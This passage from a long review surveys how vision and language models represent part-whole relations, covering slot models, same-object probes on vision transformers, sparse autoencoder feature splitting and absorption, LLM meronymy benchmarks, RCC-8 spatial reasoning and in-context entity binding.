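### The 2% and the 96%

For this, the researchers used 2,183 images from PACO. They counted a part as located if a part slot's mask had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the part's outline, and they paired each mask with at most one part. The top-down model located 2.21% of the parts and the bottom-up model 1.74%. But the top-down model attached parts to the right object 96.19% of the time, and the bottom-up model did so 97.68% of the time.

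The second pair of figures covers very few parts. A part was scored only if a mask located it and the object slot above it matched an annotated object. For every 10,000 annotated parts, the top-down model located about 221. Only 73 of those had a parent that could be scored, and about 70 had the right one. The success rate is therefore about 96% among scored parts and about 0.7% among all annotated parts.

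These few parts are also likely to be the easy ones, where both the part and the whole stand out. The top-down model looks for an object's parts only inside the region it has already assigned to that object, so once both masks fit, the parent is likely to be correct. The bottom-up model had to learn which parts to group, so its figure is better evidence of correct grouping, but that figure comes from only about 60 parts in every 10,000. When the researchers lowered the required overlap to 0.25, both models located about 10% of parts, and the share with the right parent fell to about 92%.

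The low coverage should also be interpreted with care because the masks come from a grid of 16 by 16 patches, which is too coarse for small parts. If a part fills a quarter of one patch, a mask made of whole patches can't overlap it by more than 0.25. The models were also poor at finding whole objects. At the stricter threshold, the top-down model located 4.7% of the annotated objects, and seven flat slots located 5.8%. An inspector who asked one of these models for the guard would usually get no usable mask of it, and often none of the saw either.

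### Adding labels

In *HSA*, Madan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a hierarchy that matches human concepts can't emerge without some supervision, because people made up the categories. Their model runs three slot attention modules side by side on the same features. On COCO, one has 2 slots for foreground and background, one has 6 for categories such as people or trees, and one has 11 for individual objects. People had outlined the correct regions in 10% of the training images. An alignment term in training pushes each slot to resemble a slot at the next level up.

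The researchers removed the labels and the alignment in turn. The scores are for the adjusted Rand index, this time with the background included.

| Training | Foreground | Categories | Individual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.3 | 39.0 | 35.2 |
| Alignment only | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.6 |
| Labels only | 66.9 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| Both | 67.0 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the labels. Even with labels for only 1% of the images, the model beat every unlabelled flat model in the comparison at all three levels. Alignment, the term meant to connect the levels, barely changed the masks.

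Madan and colleagues keep it because they believe it makes the groupings more consistent. The full model grouped individual objects under a category slot correctly 94.7% of the time, but one set of separately trained flat models reached 94.3%. The full model's individual slots also fitted inside its category slots about as well as those of SPOT, another flat model trained separately for each level (86.4% against 86.3%).

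None of the three levels contains parts. The finest level has whole objects, and each person belongs to the region "people" as a member of a collection rather than as a part. The model did sometimes separate a skier's poles from the skier, but this counted as a mistake because the annotators had not separated them. Labels can set how finely a network divides an image, but the network then learns the annotators' choice, and other sensible divisions lower its score.

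### Returning several answers

When a person clicks on a wheel in an image, they could mean the car, the wheel or the hubcap. The segmentation model SAM (Segment Anything, 2023) therefore returns three masks, which typically cover a whole, a part and a subpart, and estimates how good each one is. In training, only the mask closest to the correct answer counts towards the error, so if the annotator outlined the car, the network isn't penalised for also proposing the wheel.

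SAM learned from about a billion masks, so it doesn't show how a network could find these levels unaided. Brady and colleagues (2024) contrast such systems with the many animal species that separate objects without masks or language. SAM also doesn't record how its three masks are related. The wheel's mask lies inside the car's, but so does the mask of a driver visible through the window, who isn't part of the car.

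Later segmenters, including GraCo (2024) and UnSAMv2 (2025), take a click and a granularity setting as input, so the same click can return the wheel at one setting and the car at another. The user then decides how finely to divide the object, which suits an inspector who already knows to look for a guard.

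## Do ordinary vision networks learn what belongs together?

Most ordinary vision networks have no slots, capsules or granularity settings. They learn a task such as naming the main object in a photograph or filling in hidden patches. They might still learn part-whole structure if it helps with that task. Researchers check for this by examining a network's weights and activity after training.

### A car detector made of parts

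In the 2020 article *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, affect those in the next. An earlier neuron excites a later one through positive weights and inhibits it through negative weights. Each connection in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights, so it also shows where an earlier feature must appear to have an effect.

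One neuron fairly late in the network detects cars. It combines earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Suppose the weights for windows are +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and the weights for wheels are the reverse. An upright car scores 2 and an upside-down car scores −2. A window and a wheel that both appear at the top score 0.

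This is a small piece of a part-whole hierarchy, directed from part to whole because the wheel detector feeds the car detector. But it is stored in the weights, which are the same for every image. The car detector's activity shows that wheels and windows are in roughly the right places, though not which wheel belongs to which car when two are parked close together.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, instead of forming another car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them by the overall pattern. But someone reading the network neuron by neuron would lose track of the car. A connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

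These are case studies of one network, and Olah and colleagues call their evidence that other networks form similar circuits anecdotal. Most recent work is on vision transformers and examines the embeddings of whole patches instead of single neurons.

### A probe for "same object"

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe could tell from the embeddings of two patches if both patches belong to the same object. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, without changing the network, to test what information is present there.

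The simplest version, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the two embeddings x and y. The version that worked best was quadratic:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned number and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. To see why multiplication helps, suppose a network marks every patch of one saw with +1 and every patch of another saw with −1. The sum of two marks is 2 or −2 for patches of the same saw and 0 for patches of different saws, so no single cut-off separates "same" from "different". The product is 1 for the same saw and −1 for different ones. Attention also compares embeddings by multiplying them, which is why Li and colleagues expected the information to take this form.

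The probes were trained on ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | How it was trained | Best accuracy | Points above 72.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | unlabelled images | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| DINOv2-Base | unlabelled images | 87.5% | 14.9 |
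| DINOv2-Large | unlabelled images | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | unlabelled images | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| Supervised transformer | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP | matching images to captions | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE | filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 3.7 |

The probe removed about 64% of the constant answer's errors for DINOv2-Large and about 14% for the masked autoencoder (MAE). All these networks are transformers, so Li and colleagues conclude that the ability comes from the training task, not the architecture. DINO's training rewards similar outputs for different crops of the same image, which they think encourages the network to learn features of whole objects.

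They also tested DINOv2-Large on an image with identical red cars. In the middle layers, the probe could tell the cars apart. In later layers, it increasingly treated them as one object, and a patch's position became harder to work out from its embedding. Identical patches differ only in position, so a network that discards position can no longer separate them.

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues used the probe to isolate the part of each embedding that carries it, then shuffled those parts among the patches of an image. When they retrained a segmentation layer on the shuffled embeddings, its mIoU for individual objects (overlap with the correct outlines) fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. DINO's own training error rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average signal of its true object, the mIoU for individual objects rose to 37.0%.

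This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but shuffling any useful information would probably hurt performance somewhat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that binding improves performance. They also report that the signal correlates with attention in the next layer, but the correlations in their examples are 0.16 and 0.20, so the signal accounts for at most about 4% of the variation in attention.

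### How far the signal reaches

A probe can score well on "same object" by using cues that only correlate with it, such as nearness or similar texture. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, tested this with images of two identical blobs. They rotated the patches, or swapped their positions within a blob, so that the outline no longer ran smoothly from one patch to the next. The probes became less accurate but still did far better than the 50.1% a constant answer would score. So an unbroken outline contributes to the signal, but other cues account for much of it. Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads (separate attention units within a layer), mostly in the first four layers, that respond when a curve continues from one patch into another. Disabling five of these heads often reduced the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones.

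Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured the effect of distance. Taking only pairs that really belong to one object, Singal found that the probability of the probe answering "same" falls with the distance d between the patches, roughly as

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c.

Here, λ sets how quickly the signal fades and c is the level at which it stops falling. On COCO photographs, the fitted values were λ ≈ 5.5 patches and c ≈ 0.43 for DINOv3, and λ ≈ 7.6 and c ≈ 0.42 for CLIP.

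Singal doesn't report a, but the nearest pairs in DINOv3 averaged 0.69. If they were about 1.5 patches apart, a would be about 0.34. The formula then gives:

- At 2 patches: 0.34 × exp(−2/5.5) + 0.43 ≈ 0.67.
- At 11 patches: 0.34 × exp(−11/5.5) + 0.43 ≈ 0.48.

The probe learned from equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, so a score of 0.5 is neutral. When two patches of the same object are far apart, the probe leans slightly towards "different".

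The exact numbers depend on the probe. In DINOv3, all three types of probe showed a fall from near to far pairs, ranging from 0.19 to 0.44. Singal also points out that some fall is expected, because nearby patches tend to look alike.

Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects covering 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects covering 64 or more. Singal attributes this to distance, since only a large object can contain patches that are far apart. In DINOv3, pairs at the same distance scored about the same regardless of object size. But even the closest pairs in objects of 8 to 16 patches averaged only 0.74, so distance may not explain the near-perfect accuracy for the smallest objects.

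Confusion between objects of the same class matters more for the factory inspector, who may have two saws on one bench. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, and the gap remained when Singal compared pairs at equal distances. A simple measure of embedding similarity gave a gap of only about 5 or 6 points, so similar appearance explains only part of the problem. On COCO the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for small objects, where the signal is otherwise strongest.

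### Telling individuals apart by where they read

The embeddings may be the wrong place to look for information about individual objects. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test in which all the patches belong to objects of one category in the same image. In an image of zebras, every pair of patches from one zebra is matched with a pair from two different zebras, with the same distance and direction between the patches, so neither nearness nor category can help identify which pairs come from the same animal.

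They scored eight networks by AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair gets a higher score than a random different-object pair. Chance is 0.5. Similarity between embeddings gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63, while the best measures taken from the attention heads gave 0.62 to 0.81.

MAE did as well as any network on this test. Its attention scored 0.812, against 0.810 for DINOv3. Yet MAE had by far the weakest result in the study by Li and colleagues, and Singal's probe found almost no signal in it, with an AUC of 0.54. Those two studies used a larger version of MAE, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that MAE separates individual objects in a form that a probe on its embeddings mostly misses.

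Sabri and colleagues explain the result by where each patch gets its information. They average the positions a patch attends to, weighted by attention, and call this average the patch's address. A patch that gives half its attention to row 2, column 3 and half to row 4, column 5 has the address row 3, column 4.

Patches of one object tend to share an address even when they look different. Addresses predicted whether two body parts, such as a head and a torso, belonged to the same person with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for similarity between embeddings. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a scene, each copy had its own address. When the researchers moved one copy, its address moved with it, while the other copy's address barely changed.

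They also changed the network's activity directly. In each of 215 scenes, they edited the attention query of a patch on person A, replacing its location-selecting part with that of a patch on person B. At that attention head, the patch's attention moved from A towards B, while a random change of equal size had little effect. This shows that the edited part controls where that head attends. Later heads that distinguish individuals still favoured A, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole network then assigns the patch to person B.

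Grouping patches by this part of the query separated repeated objects with an FG-ARI of 0.615. The same method applied to DINOv2's final features scored 0.289, and the slot model SPOT scored 0.356. An ordinary network can contain better information about individual objects than a slot model extracts. However, the method still breaks the background into fragments, and FG-ARI doesn't count this because it ignores the background.

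### Belonging together has no direction

A person's head and torso share an address because they belong to the same person, but the address doesn't mark the head as part of the person. Singal's test of parts has the same limitation. It used ADE20K's annotations to pair a patch on a part, such as a handle, with a patch on its whole, such as a mug. The probe grouped these patches as often as it grouped two patches within the whole, and far more often than two patches from unrelated objects, though Singal gives no figures for this comparison.

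Singal concludes that the network groups a part with its whole instead of treating it as a separate object. This is correct if the question is whether the two belong to the same object, but parthood is a different relation because it holds in only one direction. Two things can also belong to the same object without either being part of the other, as a car's wheel and door do.

"Same object" is also transitive, at least when objects don't overlap. A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive can only sort patches into separate groups. It can put a saw's patches in one group and a hammer's in another, but it can't put a group for the saw's guard inside the saw's group. So even perfect answers for every pair of patches would give only a flat list of objects.

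The probe's scores are graded, which leaves one way to find parts nested within wholes. If two patches on a mug's handle scored higher than a patch on its handle and one on its bowl, the same distance apart, a high cut-off would separate the handle from the bowl. A lower cut-off would group them together as the mug. Singal's comparison doesn't isolate this case.

There could also be a directed signal that these studies were unable to detect. Suppose a wheel patch is (1, 0), a car-body patch is (0, 1), and the only non-zero entry of W is a 1 in the first row and second column. Then xᵀWy is 1 from the wheel to the body and 0 from the body to the wheel. Li and colleagues and Singal required W to be symmetric, which would replace the 1 with two entries of 0.5 and give 0.5 in both directions. Sabri and colleagues averaged attention scores over the two directions, which also removes any difference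 between them. These were sensible choices for studying whether two patches belong to the same object.

### What a probe can prove

When a probe succeeds on new images, the network's activity must contain the information the probe extracts, but how much it extracts depends on the probe. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) fed DINOv2 with images of 18 coloured shapes, drawn from 64 possible colour-shape combinations, and measured how much the embeddings revealed about which combinations were present.

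| What the probe read | Type of probe | Information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One summary embedding of the image | linear | 14.3% |
| One summary embedding of the image | quadratic | 44.9% |
| One summary embedding of the image | four-layer network | 48.5% |
| All patch embeddings | attention with quadratic readout | 92.2% |

Each figure is a lower bound, since a better probe might recover more. Someone who tried only the linear probe on the summary would conclude that DINOv2 hardly binds colours to shapes, even though the patches hold nearly all of the information about which colour goes with which shape.

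Failure to find information in a network's features is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, as the MAE results also suggest. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) gives another example. A standard method that groups patches by feature similarity finds objects far less well with DINOv2 and DINOv3 than with the original DINO. The paper traces this to a set of directions that account for most of the variation in the newer networks' features and so largely determine which patches count as similar. Scaling those directions down closes most of the gap.

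Huang and colleagues point out that a successful probe may find information that the network's own later stages can't use. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports such a mismatch in vision-language models. A linear probe could read details of diagrams both from the vision encoder and after they had passed into the language model, yet the models' predictions about the diagrams failed. If a probe finds that the guard is missing, the model still may not say so.

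A successful probe also doesn't show where in the image the information came from. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, 2026) tested modern vision transformers on labelled parts and found that each part's embedding contains information from the whole object. If a probe was trained on photographs of complete saws, it might therefore detect a guard where one is missing, because the patches where the guard should be also contain information about the blade and housing. Aniraj suggests two-stage systems as a promising remedy.

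Changing a network's activity directly gives stronger evidence that it uses a signal, especially with a control such as the random change of equal size that Sabri and colleagues tried. But their experiment tested the grouping of whole people, so a similar experiment on parts remains to be done.

### Looking for levels of parts

Several studies from 2026 look for parts inside vision transformers, usually by clustering patch embeddings. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) sorted patches into 97 clusters and found different groupings in two sizes of DINOv2 with registers (extra tokens that aren't tied to any patch). The base version mostly separated animals by species, such as cats, bears and elephants, while the large version grouped faces with faces and legs with legs across species.

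This shows that the larger network represents kinds of parts, but it doesn't connect a particular face to the animal it belongs to. A cluster of faces is closer to a "kind of" relation than a "part of" relation, because a cat's face is a kind of face. The two versions also group the same patches by different criteria, and neither set of clusters is nested inside the other.

Clustering DINO's features within a single object comes closer to finding its parts. Rawlekar and Gupta (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, report that this finds meaningful parts but blurs their edges. Among more than 26,000 patches, those that crossed a boundary between parts were harder to assign to either one. A small guard may cover only a few patches, most of which would cross its edge. Rawlekar and Gupta's method takes boundaries from ordinary image segmentation and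 uses DINO's features to group the resulting regions, without further training. It did better than other training-free methods on four image datasets.

Other studies use two levels of parts but impose the link between them. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) divides birds, cars and aircraft into six coarse parts and 16 finer ones, such as the front and side of a car. The method requires every fine part to lie inside a coarse part, so the nesting isn't evidence that the network had such a hierarchy. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also imposed a hierarchy on DINOv2's features, using two-level slots that located only about 2% of annotated parts. The low score shows that this way of extracting parts works badly, but the features may still contain them.

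*RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) changes the network so that patches can exchange information only through a small set of registers. After training without part labels, each register specialises in a region that resembles an object part. The network beat its baselines by an average of 12 mIoU points on five segmentation tests. This suggests that a modest change in architecture can encourage a network to form parts, but the registers are not arranged in a hierarchy, so a register for a wheel is not placed under one for a car.

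*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) comes closest to testing for a directed relation. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. This version learns one dictionary for whole images, another for patches, and a matrix that links them. The row for "car" might have large entries for "wheel" and "window" and zeros almost everywhere else. Unlike a symmetric probe, such a matrix distinguishes the whole from its parts.

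However, the tool learns the matrix during its own training, which pushes the two dictionaries into alignment, so some of the structure may come from the tool rather than the network. The matrix is also the same for every image. It could show that saws usually have guards, but to learn whether the saw in the photograph has one, the inspector would still need to look for the guard among that saw's own patches.

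## What do language models represent about parts and wholes?

A language model's training text includes manuals, parts lists and accident reports, so the model can learn that saws have guards without processing a picture of one. Suppose the factory inspector gives a chatbot a written report on two saws. To use the report, the model needs to have learned that a guard is part of a saw. It may also have to infer that a bolt in the guard is part of the saw, and it has to keep track of which saw has lost its guard. Researchers test these abilities separately, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

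### Facts about parts

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, asked GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 questions such as whether a wheel is part of a car. After each correct answer, they swapped the two words and asked whether the car is part of the wheel. They scored a pair as correct only if the model got both questions right. GPT-4 did best, with 69% correct on pairs taken from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday relations. It scored 66% when it judged statements instead of answering questions.

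GPT-4 was much better at listing parts. It produced 11,627 parts for 847 objects, and 97.5% of those the researchers checked by hand were correct. But when they turned its own lists into questions, it answered both versions correctly for only 81% of the pairs. In rare cases, the models also listed examples of an object instead of its parts, such as Luxor for "temple".

*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) tested 17 models newer than GPT-4, using dictionary definitions in place of words. A model might receive the definitions of "night" and "day" and have to choose whether the first is a part of the second, has it as a part, is a kind of it, has it as a kind, or is its opposite. The model then gets the same definitions in reverse order, and it is scored as correct only if both answers are right. Because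 the words themselves are missing, the model can't rely on how often words like "wheel" and "car" appear together.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of pairs of a given type that a model finds with the share of its answers of that type that are correct. The maximum is 1.

| Model | Kinds, no examples | Kinds, five examples | Parts, no examples | Parts, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
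| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Aya Expanse (8B) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Small trained classifier | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

No model scored above 0.20 on parts. Without examples, the models on average answered correctly in both orders for 3% of the part-whole pairs. For another 27%, their two answers were consistent but wrong, and in most of these cases they treated the part as a kind of the whole, as if night were a kind of day.

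These scores probably understate the models' abilities, because the models had to reply with a single digit and with their reasoning switched off. There are also no human results for comparison. The classifier had learned from similar pairs, so it could pick up how common each relation is, but its score does show that the definitions contain usable information. The scores may also depend partly on how readily a model picks the labels for parts, which might explain why Aya Expanse, a small model, did so much better on parts than GPT-5.6 Luna.

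### Reasoning with parthood

In *Dialectical language model evaluation* (2023), researchers asked an early version of ChatGPT what follows if x is part of y and y is part of z. It answered that x is a subcomponent of y and y is a subcomponent of z. Its example was a tyre, a car and a garage, which doesn't work because a car in a garage isn't part of the garage.

Testing transitivity with everyday words is difficult because people disagree about the right answers. The linguist Alan Cruse held that transitivity stops wherever one thing is attached to another. Fingers are part of the hand, but the hand is attached to the arm, so on this view the fingers aren't part of the arm, though many people would say they are. Proietti and Lenci left transitivity out of their tests because its status is so unclear, so their results don't show whether a model would accept that a feather is part of a bird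 because it is part of a wing, but reject the claim that a musician's finger is part of an orchestra.

Formal tests avoid the problem by defining relations between regions of space, where parthood is always transitive. The best known is RCC-8, the Region Connection Calculus with eight relations:

| Relation of x to y | Abbreviation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | DC | a saw and a hammer across the room |
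| Touching from outside | EC | a saw and the bench it stands on |
| Partly overlapping | PO | a saw and a beam of light that falls on half of it |
| Part that reaches the edge | TPP | the handle and the saw |
| Part that doesn't reach the edge | NTPP | the motor and the saw |
| Whole, with y as a part that reaches its edge | TPPi | the saw and the handle |
| Whole, with y as a part that doesn't | NTPPi | the saw and the motor |
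| Equal | EQ | the saw and itself |

Most questions require composing two relations. For example, if the handle is a part of the saw (TPP) and the saw partly overlaps the beam of light (PO), how might the handle be related to the beam? The handle could be separate from the beam (DC), touch it from outside (EC), lie partly in it (PO), or lie wholly in it, either reaching its edge (TPP) or not (NTPP). These five relations are the correct answer, and the other three are impossible.

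*An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* (2023) found that ChatGPT-4 did much better than chance but fell far short of producing a correct composition table. *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (2024) tested several models on 49 compositions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but about 20% of its answers included a relation from z to x when the question asked for x to z.

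Cohn and Blackwell (2026), in *QSTRBench*, have since tested 32 models, the newest from December 2025. An answer had to list every possible relation and no others. Besides compositions, the questions covered the reverse of each relation and its neighbours, which are the relations that could come next if the regions gradually moved or changed shape. The table shows the best results for three versions of the calculus. RCC-5 ignores whether regions touch, and RCC-22 adds relations for hollow shapes, such as a cup with coffee inside it.

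| Calculus | Questions | Best model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCC-5 | 35 | o3 | 35 |
| RCC-8 | 80 | GPT-5 | 74, 75 and 77 in three runs |
| RCC-22 | 528 | Grok 4 | 415 |

Over three runs on RCC-8, GPT-5 got 191 of 192 compositions right but only 11 of 24 questions about neighbours. Most of its mistakes about neighbours involved equality. Weaker models also had trouble with parthood itself. If x is a proper part of y, and y is a proper part of z, then x must be a proper part of z, but GPT-4o added that x and z might be equal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash listed several impossible relations.

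Models could have memorised RCC-8 from published papers, so Cohn and Blackwell also changed how they presented it to one model, o1. When they swapped the relations' names without changing the definitions, o1 still answered 80% of the questions correctly, evidently by using the definitions it was given. With invented names and text diagrams in place of definitions, it scored only 53%. Models don't always follow new definitions, however. In an example from *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the instructions reverse the direction of "has part", but the model keeps using the ordinary direction.

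Models seem to score much higher when they reason before answering. GPT-5.1 wrote an average of 24 tokens (word fragments) per question and scored 22% on the whole benchmark, whereas its predecessor GPT-5 wrote 4,149 and scored 90%. The one-digit answers in the definitions test may therefore understate what those models can do.

Even a perfect score on RCC-8 wouldn't answer the inspector's main question. RCC-8 is a calculus for inferring what follows from stated relations between regions. A model can't use it to determine whether the guard is on the saw, or whether something that overlaps the saw is one of its parts.

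### Keeping track of what belongs to what

An inspector's report may describe one saw with a guard and one without. A language model can't use its general knowledge to determine which saw has the guard, so it has to bind each description to the right saw as it processes the text.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts. In one, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model must say which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches the same internal tag, called a binding ID, to "Alice" and "France", and a different one to "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's and names that country's capital, Bangkok.

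The tags appear to be vectors that the model adds to its embeddings. Suppose each embedding has just two numbers, the first for the content and the second for the tag. "Alice" is (3, 1), "France" is (5, 1), "Bob" is (6, 2) and "Thailand" is (8, 2). Adding 1 to the second number for France and subtracting 1 from the second number for Thailand gives (5, 2) and (8, 1). Bob's tag now matches France's, so the model should answer Paris when asked about Bob. Swapping the tags of Alice and Bob as well should restore the original answers.

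Feng and Steinhardt made these changes in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using the average differences between tags across many texts. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that fitted the original text.

| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
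| Both | 97% | 99% |

Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 97% or higher, so the model does seem to use the tags to answer.

Tags alone wouldn't prevent the superposition catastrophe if the model added all its embeddings together, because the sum would be the same no matter which items shared a tag. The tags work here because each word keeps its own embedding.

Swapping the positions that the model encodes for the two people had almost no effect, so the tags are not simply positions in the text. But *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the embeddings also encode the order in which the text mentions things, and that changing this encoded order changes the binding.

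Order works well for two people and less well for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three ways in which a model could find the answer by running it on two texts:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
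| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the model's activity at the last word of the second text into the same place in the first, just before the model would retrieve the answer. Without this change, the answer to the first question is tea. After it, the answer depends on what the copied activity contains:

- A positional mechanism carries "group 2", which gives jam.
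- A lexical mechanism carries "Ann", which gives ale.
- A reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer itself, "pie", which gives pie.

The reflexive mechanism is useful, though it looks redundant, because these models process text in only one direction. By the time a model reaches "tea" in "Tim loves tea", it has already processed "Tim" and can't go back to add "tea" to that embedding. To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs another way to link "tea" to "Tim".

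Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. With twenty groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, its signal spread over neighbouring groups and it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, while the other two mechanisms had more influence. A formula that combined the three predicted the model's output with 95% agreement.

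Bindings can also change partway through a text, as when a mechanic moves the guard from one saw to the other. According to *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), after such a change a model works out the new pairing only for the item it is asked about and doesn't update its record of everything else. So a probe might find an out-of-date list of guards inside a model that still answers correctly.

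*Slot Machines* (2026) found that a single token's embedding can describe both the current entity and the previous one. The models it tested made only limited use of the description of the previous entity. Newer frontier models can do a task that those models couldn't, so they may have a better mechanism.

Distance also causes failures, at least in small models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right when the relevant pairing was far back in an artificial text. When the researchers restated the pairing near the question, the model got 399 right. The inspector could likewise repeat which saw is which just before asking about the guard.

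Mistakes like these matter more when a model acts. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that agents from every model family tested sometimes used the right tool on the wrong thing, such as emailing the wrong Alex, but never chose the wrong tool. Some requests were truly ambiguous. In those cases the agent should have asked before acting, but it may not have lost track of a pairing.

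These results show that language models can bind things together, but a shared tag has no direction. It can link a guard to a saw the same way it links Alice to France, so the model has to get "part of" from the words in between. A hierarchy would also need a chain of links, from the bolt to the guard and from the guard to the saw, but the experiments used flat lists, so they didn't test this.

### Are sparse features the parts of a concept?

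Only some of the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are easy to interpret as parts of the model's concepts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) considers an example in which the word "growing" activates four features, the top two of which capture the "-ing" form of "grow". Together, the four describe the word's role in its sentence fairly well. But the paper uses this example because it is so clean. Most words activate more features, and some of those are hard to connect with the word's meaning.

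Which features appear also depends on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several specific features may replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. The larger dictionary may have found finer distinctions in the model, but the training objective can also cause splitting, much as extra slots can divide a car into pieces that people wouldn't call parts. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes an artificial dataset with two groups of points. A dictionary with many features can achieve a better training score on it than an ideal dictionary with one feature per group, even with unlimited data.

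A second problem, absorption, makes general features unreliable. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that start with L, in the direction (1, 0), and the rest of the meaning of "lion" lies in the direction (0, 1). The embedding of "lion" is then (1, 1). Two separate features would each need an activity of 1 to rebuild it, for a total of 2. A single "lion" feature of length 1 along (1, 1) needs an activity of only 1.41. Training rewards low total activity, so it favours the single feature. The general feature then activates for "lamp" and "lemon" but not for "lion".

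The term "feature absorption" comes from *A is for Absorption* (2024), and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) uses "lion" as an example. If a feature for "dangerous tool" were absorbed into one for "circular saw", it would not activate on circular saws, and an overseer monitoring it could wrongly conclude that no dangerous tool was present.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether a dictionary of the right size would contain a complete list of the model's smallest units. One of its two tests inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so that dictionary was incomplete. Others could replace similar features that it already had.

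The second test was to train another sparse autoencoder on the features themselves. Many were combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, so they weren't the smallest units either. A "lion" feature might break down into "animal", "Africa" and "starts with L". Leask recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, unless someone finds a better way to identify basic units. Sparse autoencoders are then useful tools, but their user helps decide where one concept ends and the next begins.

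Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after the Russian dolls, train several nested dictionaries together, each contained in the next larger one (*Position*, 2025). The inner dictionary cannot use the more specific features outside it, which encourages it to learn general features. In an artificial example from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where the correct features were known, the nested version recovered general and specific features separately, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder mixed them together.

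A nested dictionary arranges features in a hierarchy, but it suits kinds much better than parts. Every lion is an animal, so an "animal" feature should be active whenever a "lion" feature is. Parts don't follow this rule, because a text can discuss either wheels or cars without mentioning the other. Even if a nested dictionary put "wheel" under "car", the reason might be only that wheels usually appear in texts about cars.

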